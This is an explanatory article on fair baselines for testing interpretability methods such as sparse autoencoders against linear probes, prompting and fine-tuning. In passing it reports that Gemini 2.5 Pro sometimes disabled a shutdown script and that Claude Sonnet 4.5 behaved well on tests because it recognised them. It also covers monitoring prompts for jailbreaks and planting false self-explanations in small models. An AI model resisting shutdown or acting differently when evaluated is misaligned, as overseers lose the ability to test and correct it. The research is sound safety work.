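# Choosing fair baselines for interpretability methods on downstream tasks

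## Interpretability methods, their competitors and what a comparison must match

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its methods produce claims such as "this unit responds to legal language" or "this direction in the network's internal numbers represents deception". For large language models, there are no known correct answers to check such claims against, so researchers increasingly test them indirectly. They apply the interpretability method to a practical task and compare the result with what a competent person would achieve using a different method, called the baseline. A weak or badly matched baseline can make a useless method look good, and a baseline given an unfair advantage can hide a useful method.

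A company that runs a chatbot may want to flag prompts that ask for help with causing harm, including those that hide the request in a jailbreak, a text written to get past the model's refusals. It could do this without interpretability by describing harmful intent in a paragraph and asking a language model whether each prompt fits, or by training a classifier on labelled prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used this task to test sparse autoencoders, a method in which the field had invested heavily, and found that a plain linear classifier on the model's internal activations did better.

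### The methods and how to score them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, typically with thousands of entries. These vectors are the model's activations, and *h* denotes one of them. A white-box method reads or changes activations, weights or gradients, while a black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

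A linear probe is a linear classifier on a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the activation vectors *h*, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A probe that uses the whole activation vector is called "dense". Researchers must also choose which of a prompt's tokens to use. Many studies use only the last token, but the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages *w·h* over all tokens.

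Difference-in-means needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones:

*v* = mean(*h* | positive) − mean(*h* | negative)

The score of a new text is then *v·h*. Very few examples can be enough to define such a direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests several directions meant to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary use. One is built from sixteen pairs of prompts and another from a single pair.

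The same direction can change a model's behaviour. Steering replaces *h* with *h + αv* while the model runs, where *α* sets the strength and a negative *α* suppresses the concept. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts a case from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

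Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) begin without any concept in mind. An SAE is a small network in two parts. The encoder *f* turns an activation into a much longer vector *z = f(h)* in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as *ĥ = b + Dz*, a constant plus a weighted sum of the columns of *D*. Training minimises an average over a large body of text, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write in its common form as

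‖*h − ĥ*‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in *z*. A larger *λ* makes *z* sparser but increases the reconstruction error. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the corresponding column of *D* is a direction that researchers can also use for steering.

Latents have no labels, so a language model usually writes a short description of each one after reading texts on which the latent was strongly active, weakly active or inactive. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity serves as an interpretability score.

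Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) turn an SAE into a classifier in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They average each latent over the positive and the negative examples, keep the *k* latents whose two averages differ most, and fit a logistic regression on those alone. From dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents, they use 16 for a probe that people can interpret and 128 for better performance. Such a probe is appealing because a classifier limited to a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

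Most of the classification studies report AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on the alarm threshold, but anyone who deploys a monitor must still choose one.

A high AUROC on data similar to the training data can be misleading. If every harmless training prompt happens to be a question, a classifier can score well by detecting question marks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests guard against this by using a different kind of data, such as jailbreaks absent from training. SAE probes seemed most likely to do best on these tests, because the question-mark pattern would have its own latent, which a sparse classifier could leave out.

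### The competitors

The linear probe is one of four baselines that recur in the literature, even though it reads activations. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Sam Marks defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, and using a probe only as a black-box classifier involves no such understanding. The probe's main drawback is that it needs labels, and, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, detecting a new concept requires training a new probe.

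Prompting means stating the task in words, and the prompt may also include a few labelled examples. For detection, a language model reads the text and classifies it. For steering, the prompt contains an instruction describing the desired behaviour. Few-shot fine-tuning uses a small set of labelled examples to update a model's weights, often through a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

In black-box querying, an investigator asks the model questions, reads its written reasoning, and changes the prompt to see what happens. Google DeepMind's team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task. The model's reasoning suggested confusion between two instructions. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied, and they saw no need to examine its internals.

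| Method | Labelled examples | Access to the model | Compute before use | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Tens to thousands per concept | Activations | Small | Almost none if the model is running anyway |
| Difference-in-means steering | One contrasting pair or more | Activations, to read and change | Small | Almost none |
| SAE probe | None for the SAE; as many as a linear probe to choose latents | Activations | Large, unless a public SAE exists | One pass through the encoder |
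| SAE steering | None if latent descriptions guide the choice | Activations, to read and change | Large, unless a public SAE exists | Small |
| Prompting | None, or a few in the prompt | Inputs and outputs | None | One model call per text, or a longer prompt |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | Tens to hundreds | Weights, or a provider's tuning service | Moderate | One run of the tuned model |
| Black-box querying | None | Inputs and outputs | None | Many queries, plus time to read the answers |
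| Text-only classifier | As many as a linear probe | None | Small | Almost none |

The last row belongs with the standard four whenever the claim is that a model "represents" something. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple features of the input text, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. The informative number is then (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

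Garg applied this to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted short word sequences in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, and the accuracy of every probe was within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations had been written to reveal the attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them. Other probes did better than the text-only classifier. In judging whether a statement is true, the classifier scored 0.49 when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

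### What a comparison can leave unmatched

If one method gets a thousand labelled prompts and its rival gets fifty, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the extra labels. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks gives the example of a technique that uses white-box access and some data about honesty to make a model more honest. Its baselines should include few-shot prompting and fine-tuning with the same data, as well as a plain instruction to be honest, because a win over the instruction alone might show only that the data were useful.

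How a comparison counts training compute can bias the result in either direction. Ignoring the compute used to train the SAE on a large amount of text favors the SAE. Because one SAE can serve many tasks, counting all of that compute toward a single task favors the probe.

Trying more settings during tuning inflates the best score through luck. Suppose a researcher tries fifty equally good settings, and each test score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The best of the fifty will look about 2.2σ better than it is, compared with about 1.5σ for the best of ten. A method tuned with fifty trials would therefore appear about 0.7σ better than an equally good method tuned with ten. In practice, errors are correlated across settings, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

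Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of five baseline families and chose among them on validation data. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options, while still choosing on validation data, would improve test performance. They warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could have made SAE probes falsely appear to beat the baselines.

The layer matters too, since the best layer for one method may not suit another. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, on which difference-in-means scored 84.5 with raw activations at layer 20 and 42.3 with SAE latents at layer 25. One complete pipeline beat the other, but because the layers differ, the gap doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues worked at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because their baselines did best there, which favors the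 baselines. However, they also narrowed down the SAE settings by average test score across all data sets, which favors the SAEs. A cleaner procedure is to select the layer for each method separately, using held-out data.

A method with more access to the model has an advantage in a comparison. If a method that reads activations beats a prompt, the extra access may explain the result, and a linear probe or a fine-tuned model with the same access is a better baseline. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need open weights, while the powerful models that motivate much of the work are often proprietary. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to use the better-performing method.

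Analyst time is harder to count, and it usually favours the method that the researchers invented. Marks and his co-workers built SHIFT, which finds and removes gender-related units inside a model so that a classifier of professions does not rely on gender. They compared it with the only reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the training biographies and training an ordinary classifier was competitive. He advises researchers to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one they know. Analyst effort can also help the baseline. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find and remove misleading patterns in their data, and the linear probe then benefited from the cleaner data.

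The most serious mismatch arises when one method is given the correct answer and its competitor is not, because this can change the task itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a method that repairs a model's wrong answers by adjusting SAE latents until the model outputs the known correct word. Its success rate is weak evidence of how well a system would perform if it first had to detect that an answer is wrong. Someone who picks a latent after learning which concept to look for has the same advantage.

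The comparison can also be biased against SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are weaker for acting on known concepts but powerful for finding unknown ones. When the concept is known, people can label examples of it, which gives a supervised probe most of what it needs. In a discovery task, the probe has no such labels because the method must propose the concept itself.

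How much a comparison should match depends on its purpose. Marks separates a "fair fight", in which all methods follow the task's restrictions, from a "no holds barred" contest, in which a competing method may also use better data collected for the purpose. SHIFT was built for the first, and Marks says it would lose the second. A fair fight tests whether an insight about the model is real. The engineer with the chatbot needs to decide what to install, so for her a win still counts if it comes from gathering more labels.

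### From reconstruction error to downstream tasks

For some years SAE researchers could avoid these problems because they mainly compared SAEs with one another, on how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few latents they used. Both are easy to measure and improve, but have no agreed link to usefulness. Google DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, later wrote that it could have progressed much faster with tests on practical tasks. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but the team could not say what reducing the error without eliminating it allowed anyone to do.

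Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues describe a degenerate SAE in which most latents detect specific word pairs and the few others do all the reconstruction. Its latents would have a very high average interpretability score, but the SAE would explain almost nothing about the model.

From 2025, several groups asked for a different kind of evidence. Smith and colleagues looked for "a task that can be described without making any reference to interpretability", and Marks used nearly the same definition. Making a model more honest is such a task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour is not, since only an interpretability method could attempt it. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that if SAEs really advance understanding, they should improve results on some real task that is hard to fake. On AxBench, a benchmark that applies this kind of test to steering, prompting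 and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods.

Google DeepMind's team made the change a general policy in its *Pragmatic Vision*, which team leader Neel Nanda presented in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (1 December 2025). Each project is tied to a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test directly, such as controlling evaluation awareness in future models. Under this policy, researchers should first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Orgad and colleagues similarly argued in 2026 against "grading on a curve", by which they mean comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

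The policy has critics. David Bau defended curiosity-driven research in 2025 because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 steering work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research. Google DeepMind's team concedes that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Smith and colleagues are also cautious about single results, because a success may be cherry-picked and a failure may come from a task that never suited the method.

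## What theory says about when model internals can add anything

A comparison can match labels, compute and tuning and still reveal nothing about interpretability if the answer was available without looking inside the model. An investigator who asks a model why it rejected an application and gets a complete and honest reply does not need its activations. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool seems to help but plain prompting would have produced the same information.

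Their benchmark controls for this by planting rules in small language models. Each model answers yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower, and follows a random decision tree that uses one to four of those fields. Some models learn to explain their true rule, some learn to explain a false one, and some get no training in explanation. An agent sees ten of one model's answers and must predict the others.

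### A ceiling on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add in such a test. The limit uses five quantities:

- *X* is a new input, and *Y* is the model's yes-or-no answer to it.
- *D* is the transcript of earlier questions and answers (here *D* has nothing to do with an SAE's decoder).
- *V* is any explanation that the evaluator has obtained from the model.
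- *W* is the output of the white-box tool.

Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, plus *X*. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is how much knowing *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

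The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore *W*. For the right side, let *p* be the probability of "yes" before the evaluator sees *W*, and *q* the probability afterwards. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so its expected accuracy goes from ½ + |*p* − ½| to ½ + |*q* − ½|, a gain of at most |*q* − *p*|. Pinsker's inequality limits |*q* − *p*| to the square root of half the divergence between the two distributions. The average of that divergence is the mutual information.

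A gain of 5 percentage points therefore needs at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss. If the evaluator starts at 50% and the tool moves the probability to 55% or 45%, almost exactly 0.005 nats raises accuracy by 5 points. But a tool can also provide far more information without improving accuracy. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure of "yes" and the tool moves this to 80% or 100%, equally often. The tool then provides about 0.075 nats, for which the limit would allow a gain of 19 points, but accuracy stays the same because the best guess is "yes" every time.

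The result is mainly useful for identifying when model internals can't add anything. If an honest explanation gives the whole rule, *V* and *X* determine *Y*, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation. A long enough transcript has the same effect. White-box methods can help when explanations are missing or false and queries are limited, which is broadly what the Pando experiments found.

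The formula is about adding *W* to *V*, but the experiments' main comparison tests *W* against *V*, because agents that receive a tool's output do not also receive the elicited explanation. A tool that does worse than the explanation might still help an agent that already has the explanation.

### Ideal predictors and real ones

Acc\* covers every possible predictor, including ones nobody could build. For a single known model, the limit is trivially 100% even without examining its internals, because the model itself counts as a predictor of its own answers. In Pando, there is still something to learn because the evaluator does not know which rule the model has.

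Monitoring prompts for harmful intent has the same difficulty. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so an ideal reader of the prompt gains nothing from them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, an early language model, using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. As long as BERT gives different sentences different vectors, the vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A representation can still change how easy that information is to extract.

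Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how far a trained probe can be from an ideal one. In theory, BERT's vector for a word is at least as informative about the word's part of speech as a fixed vector is, because the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. Yet their estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish BERT was behind by about 4% of the total uncertainty. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the mapping from vectors to parts of speech with limited data.

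Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. They fix a family *F* of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. *H*<sub>F</sub>(*Y*) is the lowest average log loss that a member of the family can reach without any input, and *H*<sub>F</sub>(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest it can reach with *X*. The usable information is the difference:

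*I*<sub>F</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>F</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>F</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

If *F* contains every function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If *F* is smaller, processing can increase it. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message carries the same information about the topic as its plain text, but a real reader can use only the plain text. Decryption adds no information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, a processed feature "can only make existing information more usable".

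A white-box tool can therefore help a real analyst who already has all the information in principle. In Pando, the analyst is GPT-5.1, a language model that tries to infer the rule from ten examples. Even if those examples determine the rule, a tool that points to the relevant fields could keep it from guessing wrong. A weak analyst may also fail to use a good tool. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy scores depend on both the tool's quality and the analyst's skill, and they also score the tools' raw signals directly.

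For trained classifiers, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a practical way to measure what a method adds to a baseline in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on the baseline's features together with the new representation and another on the baseline's features alone, then take the difference in scores. The more common procedure tests the two separately, which penalises a representation for lacking information the baseline already provides. For example, a representation might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words. Because few words are ambiguous, it would score below a baseline that encodes each word's usual part of speech, even though it would supply the information the baseline lacks. On the second layer of ELMo, another early model, the separate tests gave 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word itself, and the joint test gave 0.20.

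### Must an SAE probe lose?

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that their test was unfair to SAEs from the start. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the activations. The commenter also wrote that the latents are "basically linear", so a probe on them can learn only a subset of the functions that an ordinary linear probe can.

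An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so by the data-processing inequality the latents cannot contain more information about the label than the activations do. An ideal classifier therefore could not do better with the latents. But a linear probe is far from ideal, and a transformation that loses some information can still make the rest easier for it to use.

In a common design, each latent is *z*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, *w*<sub>i</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>i</sub>), where *h* is the activation vector. A weighted sum of such latents is a small neural network with a fixed first layer, so it can compute functions that no linear probe on the activations can. Suppose *x* is the activation's component along one direction, and examples are positive when *x* is above 1 or below −1. The latents max(0, *x* − 1) and max(0, −*x* − 1) sum to more than zero in exactly those cases. A linear probe has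 only one threshold on *x*, so it must misclassify one side or the middle.

Theory gives a reason to think that such functions matter. Many researchers believe that models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions (superposition), and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a linear probe can then fail to read a concept that the model represents linearly, because compressing many concepts into fewer dimensions can make a boundary that was linear in the concepts non-linear in the activations. With a million concepts, 100 of them active, they estimate that non-linear methods need about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096. Both estimates are rough, because they come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants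 set to one.

They tested this on synthetic data, training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. Given the true concept directions, an algorithm that solved for the active concepts separately for each example led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size tested. When the algorithm had to learn the directions itself, it still beat a linear probe, 92% to 83%, with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind with more. SAEs had no consistent advantage at any size, mostly because they had learned the wrong directions. Replacing their encoder with the slower per-example algorithm did not help.

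On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the slower algorithm averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification tasks, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. These tasks do not test on held-out combinations of concepts, so they don't show whether the large advantage on synthetic data carries over to language models. The results do suggest that current SAEs lose because they learn poor directions, so a better dictionary could still win.

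### Few labels and shifted data

Restricting what a classifier can learn sometimes helps. Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can pick up from its training data into three parts. Noise is a pattern in the particular training examples that disappears on new examples of the same kind. A spurious correlation, like the question marks that appeared only in harmless prompts, holds for all data of that kind but fails elsewhere, while true signal holds everywhere.

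With few labels, a probe can easily fit noise. A dense probe on activations with several thousand entries can usually fit even a random labelling of a hundred examples, while a probe limited to 16 fixed latents usually cannot. In practice the difference is smaller, because choosing the 16 latents from many thousands allows some overfitting, and dense probes normally have a penalty on large weights that limits it. SAE probes can therefore win with few labels only if a short list of latents fits real concepts better than small dense weights do. The harmful-intent experiment was a poor test of this because it had about 4,000 training examples and both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on new data of the same kind.

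When the data shifts, a probe may fail because it relied on spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues hoped sparse probes would transfer well, on the idea that harmful intent might be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. The sparse probes transferred worse than the dense one, and the team suggested several possible explanations. Even a perfect SAE might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of latents. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them in a distorted form. Or the spurious patterns may have latents as clean as those for the true signal.

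The last possibility is a problem for the whole argument, because sparsity favours simple patterns whether or not they are true. The question-mark latent was one of the best at separating the team's early training data, so a rule that keeps the latents with the largest differences would have kept it. Something other than the labels has to rule it out. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on positive X-rays from one hospital and negative ones from another. More data of this kind would not help distinguish the disease from the hospital. A person who can read the classifier's concepts could remove those related to the hospital, much as SHIFT removed gender, which would add knowledge that isn't in the labels. One sceptic in the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post doubted that the problem would arise often in practice,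 since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data.

### What sparse probing tests

Sam Marks thinks the negative results reveal little about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, he thinks a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That might have been true, but it is a claim about classification, and the evidence against it should lower expectations of interpretability generally. He would accept a test in which a person uses their understanding to choose which latents the probe may use.

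Neel Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a close second place, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He added that other failed applications and known defects of SAEs had also reduced his confidence, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved.

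Marks is right that a sparse probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the SAE's quality. If harmful intent is a blend of two hundred concepts, a probe restricted to sixteen will miss most of it. But Smith and colleagues also trained dense linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. Compared with probes on the original activations, these lost 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC on the shifted data and less than 0.003 on familiar data. Sparse selection cannot explain that loss, so at least part of the gap comes from what the SAE leaves out, which supports Nanda's view.

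The reader who made the information-loss argument also raised a better objection. The model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but doesn't exactly match the benchmark's definition, and an SAE that captured the model's concept faithfully would lose points for it. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Pando does this, since *Y* is the model's own answer.

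### Whether a linear probe counts as interpretability

The implications of a probe's win depend partly on whether the probe counts as an interpretability method or a baseline. Marks defines a probe used purely as a classifier as a non-interpretability baseline, so when one beats SAEs, he concludes that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. This follows from his argument in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving a problem nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is real. If an ordinary classifier also solves the problem, solving it no longer provides that evidence.

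Marks makes an exception when researchers examine what a probe responds to. Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading patterns in a dataset by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. SAEs had seemed especially suited to this task. Marks considers the probe-based approach "arguably an interp technique", so its success weakens the case for SAEs but does little to weaken the case for interpretability as a whole.

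Others define interpretability more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that interpretability is more than analysis because its best techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. The essay is not about probes in particular, but by the same reasoning, a monitor built on a direction in the activations would count as a success for the field. Hewitt and colleagues use probes to study representations and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. On this broader view, a probe that beats an SAE counts only against SAEs, and it shows that model internals are useful.

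The disagreement is about what deserves credit for a result, and a second baseline can settle more of the factual question than a definition can. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.93 and a dense probe scores 0.95 on the same labels. If a fine-tuned classifier that reads only the text scores 0.90, reading the activations helped but the SAE did not. If the text classifier also scores 0.95, the activations did not improve accuracy, and the only remaining advantage of the dense probe is that it takes less compute to run.

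## Classification experiments: sparse autoencoders against supervised probes

If an SAE's latents match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be useful at least when labels are scarce or partly wrong, or when the data change after training. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 binary classification tasks. Some were simple, such as determining whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others were hard, such as determining whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The variety mattered because each earlier success with SAEs came from a single application, which might have happened to suit them.

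For the main experiments, they used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model family, and read the activations at each text's last token. They first trained probes on every SAE available for layer 20. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more latents active at once gave better probes, so they kept the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes. With *k* set to 16 or 128, this gave six SAE probes per task, all logistic regressions with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

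On the raw activations they trained five families of baseline:

- logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to at most 100 directions along which they vary most
- *k*-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, here a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

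Each baseline family had ten settings, such as ten penalty strengths or ten numbers of neighbours. Plain logistic regression was the best baseline more often than any other, so the extra flexibility of the other methods seldom helped.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available alongside the usual methods. They called their test the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. For each task, it works as follows:

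1. Train all the baselines on the training data.
2. Keep the one with the highest AUROC on the validation data, which are labelled examples reserved for making this choice.
3. Measure its AUROC on the test data, which play no part in the choice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the SAE probes added to the candidates.
5. Subtract the test score in step 3 from the new one.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best SAE probe scores 0.92. A practitioner with both would use the SAE probe. If the baseline then scores 0.90 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.89, having the extra option has lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.01.

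Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks it picked the same baseline it would have picked without SAE probes, so the whole decline comes from the 14 tasks where an SAE probe scored best on validation data. On average, those probes did worse on test data than the baselines they replaced.

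Choosing the best probe by test score would have hidden this. Suppose a researcher trains probes on ten SAEs, each probe is exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.02, which is typical for a true AUROC of about 0.85 measured on 300 balanced examples. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.03 too high on average (1.54 × 0.02), so the researcher will report a gain that doesn't exist. If the researcher chooses the probe on validation data instead, the selection inflates only the validation score, and the chosen probe's test score is right on average.

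Counting wins by test score is misleading for the same reason. A method that is never better can still have a win rate well above zero. If SAE probes were truly 0.01 worse than the baseline on every task, they would still score higher on about 36% of tasks, given independent errors of 0.02 in both scores. The real figure would be lower because both probes are tested on the same examples and so share some of the error.

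### The first write-up and its reversal

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reached the opposite conclusion in the first version of this work, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, which they published a few months before the paper, after a two-week research sprint. They tested more than 60 datasets at various training sizes. SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time overall and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes could win on more than 40% of datasets, and at higher rates of corruption on more than 60%. They recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

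For the data-scarcity results, Kantamneni and Engels used the best of five baselines by test score, which favoured the baselines. However, they also chose one SAE, with a million latents, because it beat the baselines on test data most often. Even a real win on a quarter of datasets would help only someone who could tell in advance which datasets those were.

Kantamneni and Engels later explained that the SAEs' earlier wins were probably luck, because validation scores did not reliably identify the better method on noisy datasets. They describe several cases in which an SAE result looked promising, but most of the advantage disappeared once they looked harder for a strong baseline. These included using SAEs to find faults in datasets and combining information from several tokens. They say they found this discouraging because they had really wanted SAEs to win.

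### Scarce data, imbalance, label noise and shifted data

For the paper, they tested four conditions in which they expected a dense probe to struggle.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
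| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two rows use a direct comparison because the quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data. With noisy labels, the validation labels are noisy too, and under covariate shift, the validation texts come from the distribution before the shift.

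The quiver test also becomes less informative with very little data. When a task has only a few training examples, many methods classify the validation examples perfectly, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe. With three examples or fewer, they had to choose the method using the training data. They chose SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks in some conditions, but with small training sets this mostly reflects the tie-breaking rule. At those sizes, the test shows that using an SAE probe by default would be no better on average than using a baseline.

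The label-noise result is more mixed than the table suggests. The SAE probe had the higher test score on many combinations of dataset and noise level, but its losses on others cancelled out those wins. A practitioner with corrupted validation labels could not have reliably told which combinations favored the SAE probe.

The "living room" task illustrates how a latent can fail under covariate shift. A single latent separated English texts that contain the phrase from those that don't with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English words than on any translation, and it did not activate on the French at all. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", did not indicate that it was limited to English. In their earlier post, Kantamneni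 and Engels attributed such failures to the Gemma SAEs' mostly English training data.

They also tried something close to the test that Marks said he would accept, in which understanding the latents guides which ones are used. For three of the shifted tasks, OpenAI's o1 model read the descriptions of the top eight latents and ranked them by relevance, placing those likely to be misleading last. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 compared with using all eight. The third task needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift, so the main problem was that the relevant latents did not carry over to the new data, rather than that misleading latents were included.

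The replication on Llama 3.1 8B, which covered every condition except covariate shift, agreed with the Gemma results. Unlike on Gemma, though, SAE probes were clearly ahead on a few tasks under standard conditions. The replication is weaker evidence because the team used only one SAE, with about 55 latents active per token, after finding on Gemma that sparser SAEs make worse probes.

The scarce-data condition also leaves out a common practical case. Someone who monitors a model for rare misbehaviour may have three confirmed examples and thousands of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear, attention and SAE probes, among others, on 1 to 10 spam emails together with 1,750 legitimate ones. Compared with training on equal numbers of each, the extra legitimate emails raised the AUROC of the five best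 probes by 0.045 on average. On a test of honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, the gain was 0.055. A comparison that discards ordinary examples to balance the classes can therefore make every method look worse than it would be in use. The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam in text messages, where the AUROC rose by 0.012 but the probes caught 3 percentage points less spam at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

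In March 2025, Smith and colleagues studied a single task in more depth, the detection of harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution examples came from other sources, including a set of harmless prompts that look toxic.

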